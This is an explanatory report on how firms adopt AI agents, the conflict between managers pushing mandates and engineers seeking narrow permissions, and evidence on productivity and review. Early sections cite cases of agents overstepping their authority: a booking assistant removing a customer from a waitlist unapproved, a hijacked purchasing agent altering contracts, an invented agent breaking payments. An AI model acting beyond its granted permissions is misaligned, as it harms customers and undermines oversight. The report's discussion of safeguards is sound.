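# Managerial Pressure and Engineer Dissent in the Adoption of AI Agents by Firms

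## What does it mean for a firm to adopt AI agents, and who has a say?

An AI agent is software that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. By mid-2026, firms in most industries were trying agents on work ranging from writing code to answering customers. Senior managers often order the adoption and expect it to save money. Practitioners, the people who build, secure, operate or review the systems, often have their own view of what an agent should be able to access. Much of the conflict between the two groups concerns permissions, meaning which systems an agent can access and who has to agree before it changes anything in them.

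### Agents and their permissions

A chatbot returns text, and a code-completion tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, but nothing happens until a person uses the output. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents differ from such tools because they run in a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test might open files, edit one, run the test, read the error message and edit again, perhaps thirty times, before an engineer looks at the work.

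What an agent can do depends on two properties, which the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person must approve its actions. For example, an agent that decides for itself how to search a company's files, but cannot alter any of them, has a lot of autonomy but can do little damage to them.

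Permissions matter because computer systems can check accounts but not intentions. An agent that runs under an engineer's login can do whatever that engineer can do, including things nobody intended. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because all the actions came from a trusted account.

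An agent can also do harm when no one is attacking it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that used an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and remove another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either change, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

As a rule of thumb, IMDA says users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Reid and colleagues want each agent to have its own identity, specified permissions and a named owner. When an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the record shows the engineer's name beside the agent's action.

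"Adopting agents" can mean very different things. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026). At seven companies, the most advanced established use was an assistant, sometimes with light agent features. Four had agents with bounded tasks such as code review or fault analysis, and one ran several agents that passed work to each other.

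### Who decides and who answers

*Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, a trade-press article from IDM, reports the Governance Institute of Australia's advice that boards should treat deploying agents as a delegation decision rather than a technology purchase. On that view, deploying an agent is like giving a new employee signing authority, and the decision concerns more people than the department that buys software. The table outlines a common division of roles in a large firm, though in a small one a single person may hold four of them.

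| Role | Sees | Wants | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Strategy papers, budgets, risk summaries | Growth without scandal | The firm's conduct, to shareholders and regulators |
| Chief executive | Competitors' moves, investors' questions | Visible progress | Results, to the board |
| Finance chief | Payroll, AI bills, forecasts | Savings that appear in the accounts | Budgets |
| Technology chief | Delivery figures, outages, vendors' offers | Faster delivery | Whether the systems work |
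| Security | Access rights, attacks, near misses | Few and narrow permissions | Breaches |
| Legal | Contracts, privacy law, claims | Records and clear liability | Compliance |
| Engineering manager | The team's workload and deadlines | To meet the targets from above | The team's output and its failures |
| Engineer | The code, its oddities, the agent's actual errors | Systems that keep running | The changes they approve, and repairs |

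Boards see the least of the daily work. *Governing AI in the agentic era* (Shaw, 2026) reports a discussion among company directors and their advisers in which Louise McElvogue, a non-executive director, said boards struggle to project costs that grow with usage. Nicholas Davis, a professor who co-directs a technology institute in Sydney, said the technology itself makes up about 20 per cent of the cost of a typical AI transformation, and people, training and infrastructure make up the rest. A finance chief who compares a software licence with a salary will miss most of that cost. Boards also have duties beyond cost. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (Australian Institute of Company Directors, 2026) says they should closely monitor AI's effects on people, including their jobs.

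IMDA suggests that leaders define the permitted uses of agents and the limits on their access to data, that product teams design, test and monitor them, and that security staff set the minimum protections. This arrangement is sensible in principle, but the people who decide the limits are some distance from those who will notice when a limit is wrong. *From Tool to Agent (2026)*, a study of workers who use decision-support software in healthcare and other fields, distinguishes authority, which belongs to whoever issues the consequential decision, from accountability, which belongs to whoever must justify it or absorb its consequences. The two fall to different people when a firm issues a mandate (a top-down commitment to AI use, ranging from a stated expectation to a rule enforced by dismissal) and an engineer has to answer for an agent that she had no authority to refuse.

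### How a change reaches customers

Production is the set of live systems that customers use. To change it, an engineer normally edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with the differences marked. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Once the change is approved and passes automatic tests, the engineer merges it into the main code, and a release process puts it into production. Changes to settings, such as a time limit or the number of servers, often go through fewer steps, although a wrong setting can stop a service as completely as wrong code can.

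An incident is an unplanned failure that needs a response. Many firms grade incidents by severity on a numbered scale, from faults that can wait until morning to failures that stop customers from using an important service and require waking people at night. Who is told usually depends on the grade, so a chief technology officer may hear about a severe incident within minutes but never hear about many small ones.

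Agents produce changes faster than people can review them. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call human evaluation both the trusted gate and a bottleneck. Two of their interviewees said that for complex or niche tasks, they could write the code from scratch faster than they could check and debug the tool's output.

### The main safeguards

A safeguard is a technical or procedural limit on an agent. Most official advice puts narrow permissions first, giving the agent only the access its task requires. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, so that the agent is unable to use a forbidden tool rather than just told not to. Human approval means that the agent must wait for a person to agree before it takes certain actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, as with system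 resets or the deletion of critical records, and they want people, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. Peer review adds a second check. It follows an old office principle, which Reid and colleagues extend to agents, that no one should both initiate and approve a consequential action.

A sandbox is an isolated test environment where an agent's mistakes cannot reach live systems. Staff in the company case study *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization (2026)* wanted something like this, so that they could try agents without affecting their software development environment. Logs record what the agent did and under whose authority, and are preferably kept where the agent cannot edit them.

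A staged rollout starts with a few users or systems and expands if nothing breaks. Singapore's government technology agency did this with coding agents in October 2025, according to IMDA. It began with its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, and built central logging before it extended access to other agencies. In separate advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a stop mechanism, which lets a person interrupt or halt the agent. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so firms also need a way to restore the earlier state. Simon Burns, a lawyer on the panel Shaw reports, told directors to assume the controls will fail and to plan for detection and repair.

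### One decision, from request to incident

In an invented example, a team of six runs the checkout service for an online shop. The service has several hundred settings, such as how long to wait for a bank's reply, how many servers to run, and which customers see a new payment option. An AI agent already monitors the service and suggests changes, and engineers check and apply about forty a day. The technology chief has promised the board savings from AI and asks the engineering manager to let the agent apply the changes itself by the end of the month.

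The engineer assigned the job finds that the only account that can change these settings can also switch off fraud checks and replace the password to the customer database. The security team refuses to give an agent that account. Building a narrower one will take two engineers two weeks, which delays the project. She also wants a person to approve every change. Forty approvals a day at three minutes each take two hours, which cancels most of the promised saving.

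Those two hours may add less safety than they seem to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests that agents send them. Of the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 47.7 per cent believed that they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. The researchers also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests. Some of those approvals are surely deserved, but reviewers who approve almost every request have little reason to keep reading them.

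So the team lets the agent change a short list of reversible settings without approval, at first on one server in twenty, and the old value returns automatically if errors rise. A person must approve any other change, and the agent has no access to fraud checks or passwords.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, similarly divides its own internal IT requests. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which includes production deployments and security changes.

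In the invented shop, the safeguards immediately make the team miss its date, while the saving appears in the technology chief's report. Suppose the manager had kept the date and used the broad account. For months nothing might happen, and the decision would look right. Then one evening the agent shortens the wait for bank replies too far, and payments fail on every server for forty minutes. Customers lose their orders and the shop loses revenue. The engineer on call spends the night dealing with the failure and writes the incident report, perhaps about a change under her name that she never saw. The technology chief answers for the incident if it is severe enough to reach the board. With the staged rollout, the same mistake would have affected about one payment in twenty.

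None of this proves that every safeguard is worth the time it takes. Spending two hours a day approving harmless settings is a waste. Engineers who expect to be blamed for a failure have a reason to overestimate its likelihood, while managers who expect credit for speed have a reason to underestimate it.

### Whether, how fast, and under what limits

Arguments over a plan like this one tend to mix three disagreements. The first is about whether to use an agent at all. An engineer might think a fixed script would adjust the settings more reliably, and IMDA accepts that fixed procedures suit some tasks better. The second is about pace, as the same engineer might welcome the agent in six months, after a trial on test systems. The third is about limits. Both sides may want the agent in production next week and disagree only about which account it runs under.

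The survey by Salerno and colleagues shows how easily an outsider could mistake an objection to an agent's permissions for opposition to agents. Among respondents, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only permissions, while 56.1 per cent would never grant administrator rights, which control a whole machine. These respondents use agents, many of them for a year or more, and still flatly refuse this one permission. A manager who takes the refusal for hostility to AI will offer encouragement or training when the engineer wanted the agent to have an account with fewer permissions. The opposite mistake is also possible. Where a firm has made enthusiasm compulsory, someone who opposes agents outright may argue about limits because that is the only objection it is safe to raise.

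### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence about these disputes comes from parties with a stake in them, including the vendors and consultancies that run many of the surveys. These surveys reach large numbers of people, but their questions and samples can be skewed towards the problem that the sponsor sells a solution to, and respondents rate themselves generously. Shaw cites research by Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI, in which 75 per cent of board members believed they knew at least as much about AI as their fellow directors. Generous self-ratings also affect academic surveys. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of survey respondents claimed to fully understand what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described a partial understanding or none.

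Leaked documents record what managers told each other at the time, with no public audience in mind. But the leaker chose which documents to release, a reporter chose which lines to quote, and a draft policy may never have taken effect. Leaked documents are most reliable as evidence when the firm confirms that they are genuine and disputes only what they mean.

Employees may say things in anonymous interviews that they would not say under their own names, but readers cannot check these accounts. People with a grievance may be quicker to talk to a journalist, while academic recruitment can produce the opposite bias. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on participants' reports rather than direct observation, that recruiting through their professional networks favoured people already aware of AI, and that only one participant represented each of four large companies.

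Companies know their own systems best and may face legal consequences for false claims, but their statements are selective. Dayos, which sells the platform its agent runs on, reports that the agent replaced an older ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. After an incident, a firm may truthfully attribute the failure to an employee's error and leave out who gave the agent its access.

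## Who decides to deploy agents, and under what pressure?

In large firms, pressure to deploy agents usually starts with senior leadership, before anyone has chosen an agent or decided what it may access. Other people then have to turn that general ambition into a change to a particular system, and the order in which they get involved affects how much influence they have.

### From ambition to deployment

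In the IBM Institute for Business Value's survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), 80 per cent reported "transformation mandates" directly from the chief executive. A mandate at this level can set a goal without specifying how to use AI to reach it. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the chief technology officer publicly announced in June 2025 that engineers would double their productivity through AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. The teams still had to work out which uses of AI would achieve this.

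Next, a product team or business unit proposes a use and seeks approval for it. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, ran workshops with 15 designers of digital products in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Management drove most formal adoption at the designers' firms, and a new tool needed sign-off from leaders, a budget, a security review and clearance from compliance staff. An agent with access to production can do more damage than a design tool, so it probably faces at least as many checks.

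A deployment may face fewer checks when IT and security teams have no part in the decision. More than two-thirds of the executives in the IBM survey said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI, and 70 per cent said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) describes security teams reacting to rollouts that management has already ordered.

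Security staff can still slow a project. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 250 senior security professionals by Apono, a company that sells access controls. Of these, 98 per cent said security and data concerns had delayed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope. A single extra review would count towards that figure, and only 21 per cent reported significant delays or reduced scope. The answers suggest that security teams can slow a project more often than they can stop it. Executives also hold back by choice. In a Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025), they tended to keep agents away from customers and critical work.

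Engineers are probably the last to be involved, when someone has to connect the agent to a real system. In the invented shop, the technology chief had already promised the board savings when the engineer discovered that the only available account could switch off fraud checks. Objecting after a senior manager has made a public promise means asking that manager to take it back, whereas the same objection at the proposal stage would only take up a meeting.

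### What twelve companies had in production

The interview study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues gives a closer view of how far deployment had got. Seven of its twelve companies had more than 1,000 employees, two had between 100 and 1,000, and three had fewer than 100. The researchers held semi-structured interviews, which averaged more than 45 minutes, and placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice in regular use:

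| Level | What the firm uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tools that individuals use without the firm providing them |
| 1 | Assistants that the firm provides |
| 2 | Agents with bounded tasks |
| 3 | Several agents that pass work to each other under human direction |
| 4 | Agents that build complete software from a general request |
| 5 | Agents that monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves |

Most of the companies were at level 1, and none was above level 3. Four of the twelve had experimented with more advanced agents than they were willing to use regularly, and the researchers attributed this gap to four barriers.

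One barrier was that the information an agent needed was spread across code, requirements and regulations that different departments maintained, and was often more than a model could take in at once. Models' training data also rarely included proprietary material, such as in-house programming languages. Confidentiality rules kept some data on the firm's premises, where staff had to use smaller and weaker models. The last barrier was that an agent may behave differently each time it runs, which makes its behaviour hard to certify.

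A project at one safety-regulated company stopped because of certification requirements. Its experimental agents broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated the severity of each, and produced a table of requirements. Safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the company could not supply them. Another company, which had its own languages and hardware, put code-review agents into regular use and reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but longer chains of automated work stayed out of production there too.

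Member companies of Software Center, a partnership between industry and universities, paid for part of the study, and its recruitment favoured people who already knew about AI. Both facts make advanced use more likely, so the modest levels it found are more telling. Better models should weaken the barriers of context and proprietary material, but they will do less to satisfy a regulator who wants documented limits. The study did not measure pressure, but it shows that an order from management is not enough to get an agent deployed when nobody knows how to check its work.

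### How strong is the pressure?

Most figures on pressure come from companies that sell products to fix weak control of agents. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by the data-security company Rubrik, has the most dramatic figures.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Security software, including for AI | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers | 67% had felt pressed to approve AI despite security concerns |
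| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik sells data recovery and tools that monitor agents and undo their mistakes | 804 executives at firms with revenue of at least US$500 million, all already running agents | 90% deploy agents faster than security teams can evaluate or govern them |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | IBM sells AI software, cloud services and consulting | 2,000 technology executives, at organisations averaging about 33,500 staff | 80% report transformation mandates from the chief executive |

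*Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a fuller version of the survey question from TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, which asked whether respondents had ever felt pushed to approve AI projects that carried "potential security or compliance risks". Almost any AI project carries a potential risk, so one uncomfortable meeting could justify a yes. The survey's stronger evidence is that one in seven respondents described their concerns as "extreme" and said the firm had overridden those concerns to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Even that answer covers AI in general, not agents specifically.

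The Economist Enterprise sample leaves out every firm that decided to wait, so the 90 per cent figure cannot represent firms as a whole. Rubrik also has a commercial interest in the study's advice, which is to assume that disruption will happen and invest in recovery, because it sells recovery products. The figure may still be roughly right for large firms that already run agents. In the IBM survey, 77 per cent of respondents said adoption was outpacing their governance, though IBM has a similar commercial interest.

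Executives may also welcome a mandate. CIO Dive (2026) described IBM's 80 per cent as executives who "feel pressure from their CEO", but a technology chief who had spent a year asking for the chief executive's backing would report a mandate too. The same article cites a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, in which 61 per cent of executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead the transition. That figure is closer to a measure of pressure, but Writer gains when executives hurry to adopt agents.

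Surveys by government statisticians and academics measure AI use rather than pressure to adopt it, and they find much less use than surveys of executives do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of around 10 per cent. Only 18 per cent of firms used AI in any business function, though the share reached 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

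By contrast, a survey of senior executives put the share of US firms using AI at 78 per cent. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers two possible reasons for the higher figure. About 30 per cent of the firms in that sample had at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2 per cent of US firms, and executives answered questions about their own AI use first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm. The surveys in the table also lean towards large organisations, so they describe the firms where most disputes over agents are likely to arise rather than the typical employer.

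Bick and colleagues come closest to measuring pressure independently, by asking workers in seven countries whether their employers encouraged them to use AI. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent in the six European countries. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics accounted for a little over half of the gap, and those differences combined with encouragement accounted for nearly all of it. Workers were more likely to use AI if their employers encouraged it or provided tools, but training did not predict use. These are correlations, and some employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it. "Encouragement" could also range from a friendly email to a performance target.

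### Why firms move together

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike even when this does not make them more efficient. They called the process institutional isomorphism. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) summarises its three forms: coercive, when outsiders such as investors or governments require a practice; mimetic, when organisations copy others that seem successful; and normative, when a profession expects the practice. A chief executive might order the use of agents because investors keep asking about them, because a rival has announced some, or because technology chiefs at conferences treat them as normal.

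The theory predicts that firms' formal arrangements will converge more than their daily work. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies this to AI and predicts that firms will have similar policies, audit procedures and sign-off rules, but that their practices will vary. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice "decoupling".

Some of the evidence fits. The twelve companies' systems ranged from simple assistants to teams of agents. Decision Marketing's *Bosses feel heat too as AI puts all heads on the block* reports a survey in which 75 per cent of executives said their firm's AI strategy was more for show than for internal guidance. But firms are far from fully converging on formal practices, since only 38 per cent of organisations in the Trend Micro survey had comprehensive AI policies.

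Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar, developed a related theory of management fashion in the 1990s. In his account, consultants, business schools and the business press persuade managers that a technique is what rational, modern managers use. Firms rush to adopt it and then abandon it when attention moves elsewhere, sometimes with little regard to whether it worked. Applied to agents, the theory predicts that firms will adopt them before seeing results and that adoption will later fall. The sponsored surveys may feed a fashion, because an executive who reads that 90 per cent of large firms are moving quickly on agents has another reason to do the same.

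*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) distinguishes between firms copying what is common and copying what visibly works, which helps to test both theories. If firms mostly copied what works, adoption should follow results. Yet only 23 per cent of the executives in the survey reported by Decision Marketing had seen a significant return from agents. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, described by TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. Both findings fit better with firms copying what is common, though neither shows what any particular firm copied.

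Firms' use of AI has not shown the fall that fashion theory predicts. Bick and colleagues report that the share of EU firms using AI stayed at about 8 per cent from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 14 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. In the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Use could still collapse later, and figures for AI in general might hide a collapse in the use of agents.

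Firms can also adopt agents at the same time without copying each other. AI tools improved quickly and became available to every firm at once, so many managers could have reached the same conclusion separately. Isomorphism and fashion seem better at explaining why announcements sound alike and arrive together than whether agents are worth having, since a useful technology can also be fashionable.

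### Adoption from below

Much of the AI used in firms arrives without orders from managers. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) draws on a representative survey of nearly 10,000 German employees from the second half of 2024. It found that 64 per cent of employees used AI tools at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. Most of the rest had found a cheap or free tool and started using it.

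About a quarter of informal users worked with AI often or always, compared with nearly half of those whose employer had introduced the tool. Informal use includes both forbidden use and use that a manager knows about and tolerates.

Cha and colleagues recall how programmers earlier resisted the expensive software management had bought and, without approval, used free alternatives instead. They wanted control over their own tools, and many engineers who now bring in a coding agent presumably want the same. When management later orders engineers to use agents, it may partly be trying to catch up with them. Such an order can improve safety if it replaces unrecorded personal accounts with logged ones. But Trend Micro reports that when security teams can only react to rollouts ordered by management, staff often turn to workarounds and unapproved tools.

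How much adoption is driven from the top seems to depend on what the tool needs. A chatbot needs only a browser. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop can run under the engineer's own login, so engineers can adopt it without a decision from management, even though it can do real damage. An agent that changes settings in production normally needs an account that somebody else must grant. The German data show a similar pattern for AI tools generally. Text tools were common among both formal and informal users, but about 50 per cent of formal users had tools that produce diagnoses or analyses, which take more work to integrate, compared with about 30 per cent of informal users.

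When middle managers in a business unit bypass IT, the technology chief sees the decision as coming from below, while the unit's staff see it as coming from above. For agents with access to important systems in large firms, the evidence suggests that senior managers set the pace and people lower down choose many of the uses. It does not support the idea that executives impose agents on a workforce that would otherwise avoid them.

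### Is competition a good enough reason?

Managers can make a reasonable case for deploying agents before they have proof of the benefits. Proof comes late, and a firm that waits for it also delays learning how to use the tools. Bick and colleagues found that European industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth over periods ending in 2024. They stress that this does not establish cause, but a chief executive whose rivals may be cutting costs cannot wait for economists to establish it.

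However, a rival's adoption is weak evidence by itself that agents are worth adopting. If nine firms each adopted agents because the others seemed to be doing so, a tenth firm learns very little from their decisions. Early adopters will also need to replace some of their work, although their staff will keep what they learned. Technology executives told the IBM Institute for Business Value that an AI model's useful life averages about 14 months.

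In the same survey, the costs of moving to cloud computing exceeded projections by 48 per cent on average, and the executives judged only a quarter of the workloads they wanted to move to another provider to be easily portable. IBM sells services that address this problem, but it is still true that a decision that made sense when the firm took it can be expensive to reverse.

Competition is therefore a good reason to start a trial on test systems, where mistakes do little harm and the firm learns whether the agent works, but a much weaker reason to skip a safeguard in production. A rival's speed does not affect whether an agent's account can switch off fraud checks. In the invented shop, building a safer account took two engineers two weeks, and few competitive advantages disappear that quickly. A firm with fifty such projects would have a queue, but it could shorten it by paying more people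 to build the accounts.

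## Do mandates and usage targets achieve what managers want?

Managers who issue a mandate usually want staff to try the tools, keep using them for real work and get more done. Mandates seem effective at getting people to try the tools. Output can also rise a lot, but in the best-documented case it changed little when the mandate was issued, then rose over most of a year as each engineer used AI more. Much of the gain disappears before software reaches users. Targets that count AI use also lead to a good deal of fake use.

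### Four kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in the consequences of ignoring them. The mildest kind is a stated expectation. In April 2025 Shopify, which sells software for online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recounts. Even this expectation had consequences, because staff had to show that AI could not do a job before they could hire someone for it.

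A usage target is an amount of AI use that staff or teams must reach. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some employers require a certain amount of time on AI platforms or a specific number of tokens, the units of text vendors use to measure and bill AI use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the report at length.

Other firms put AI use into performance ratings. Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture, said in March 2026 that AI use was "now part of how we evaluate performance", according to *Companies Are Starting to Enforce AI Use*, a newsletter article that credits the quotation to Fortune. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, enforced its mandate more strictly, and by August 2025 had dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools.

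Firms can combine these approaches, and the order of severity is only approximate. A target with no penalty may worry staff less than an expectation checked personally by the chief executive. But stricter enforcement gives staff a stronger reason to be seen using AI, whether or not it helps them, and a usage count cannot distinguish use that helps from use for show.

"You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the Post. Research he co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to do the minimum required. The Post also cites a report in which a third of organisations expected AI-related staff cuts within a year. Employees at those organisations have good reason to wonder how using the tools will benefit them.

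### An order to double output

The most detailed evidence on what follows a mandate comes from the company whose technology chief, in June 2025, gave engineers twelve months to double their merged pull requests. The mid-sized firm sells a customer-support platform and let its several hundred engineers use as much AI as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* analyzes its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Usage logs show when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code, the company's two main AI coding tools. The researchers were mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the company took no part in the analysis.

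The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each developer's output after she starts using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after she starts using AI, her output rises by 40 per cent. If her colleagues' output rises by 10 per cent over the same months, the estimated effect of AI is about 27 per cent (1.4 divided by 1.1). The method is called "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months.

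The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have moved in line with their colleagues'. It did so before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. However, if developers decided to work harder in the same month they took up AI, the method would overstate AI's effect.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of this increase came when the mandate was issued. The change linked to that date was about 10 per cent in one version of the analysis and slightly negative in another. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise that the method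 cannot attribute to individual developers' use of AI.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Other versions of the analysis put the average effect between 14 and 42 per cent, and one of those estimates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that the lowest estimates are too low because those methods attribute the company-wide surge in early 2026 to timing instead of AI use. That is plausible, but productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of the link between use and output probably comes from productivity increasing AI use.

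The gains were also uneven. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A bank or an insurer that runs on decades-old software would probably gain less than this company did, and the researchers treat their results as an upper bound. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

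None of this shows how much the mandate itself achieved. Everyone received it on the same date, so we cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes across the company at the time. Many developers started using Claude Code in the months after the announcement, and the mandate may have prompted them to start. But the company also introduced the tool around that time, and developers might have adopted a good tool without a mandate.

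### Did engineers game the number?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the number of pull requests rises mainly when engineers do more work. Once managers set a target for it, engineers also have a reason to raise the number in other ways, and they can easily split one change into three.

The researchers looked for signs of this and found few. If developers had only been responding to pressure, the count should have risen for everyone soon after the announcement, but it rose when each developer started using AI. Splitting pull requests would have made them smaller, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent.

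At April 2026 levels of use, new features per developer had multiplied by 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall, so routine maintenance did not drive the increase. Developers were active on about one more day a month, but the extra days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they cannot show that the extra work was worth doing. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, which would make pull requests bigger but no more useful. The researchers sorted changes by their titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. They also had no record of what any change accomplished, so an engineer who used AI to build a large feature that no customer wanted would have passed every check.

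### Who checked the extra code?

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to handle.

The company coped mostly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Over the same period, output grew to 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number with no human reviewer rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

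Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give and gave little of it to the extra pull requests. Salerno and colleagues found a similar shift among people who approve agents' permission requests.

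Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke, so a large increase in bad code should have raised the share. AI-written changes were also no more likely than others to be followed by a disproportionate number of fixes from the same author. This is decent evidence against a sudden, sharp drop in quality.

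Revert data is much weaker evidence about damage that takes longer to appear. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that introduced it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for months. Code that is hard to understand may never be reverted, though it will slow down the next engineer who works on it. The researchers had no data on incidents, and they could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

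The number of failures can also rise while their share of changes stays flat. At April 2026 levels of use, reverts per developer had risen by 40%. Pull requests grew faster, so the revert rate looks fine, but an engineer on call has to deal with every failure, and the larger number of successful changes doesn't reduce that work.

### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is not yet finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

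The table shows the estimates for developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Measure | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
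| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The technology chief chose to measure merged pull requests, which come at a stage where the gains are still large, so a firm could double them and release only slightly more software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. People still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for release, and faster coding does not give them more hours. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If code and human effort each accounted for half the cost of one stage, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise that stage's output by only about 26 per cent with human effort unchanged (the cube root of two is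 1.26).

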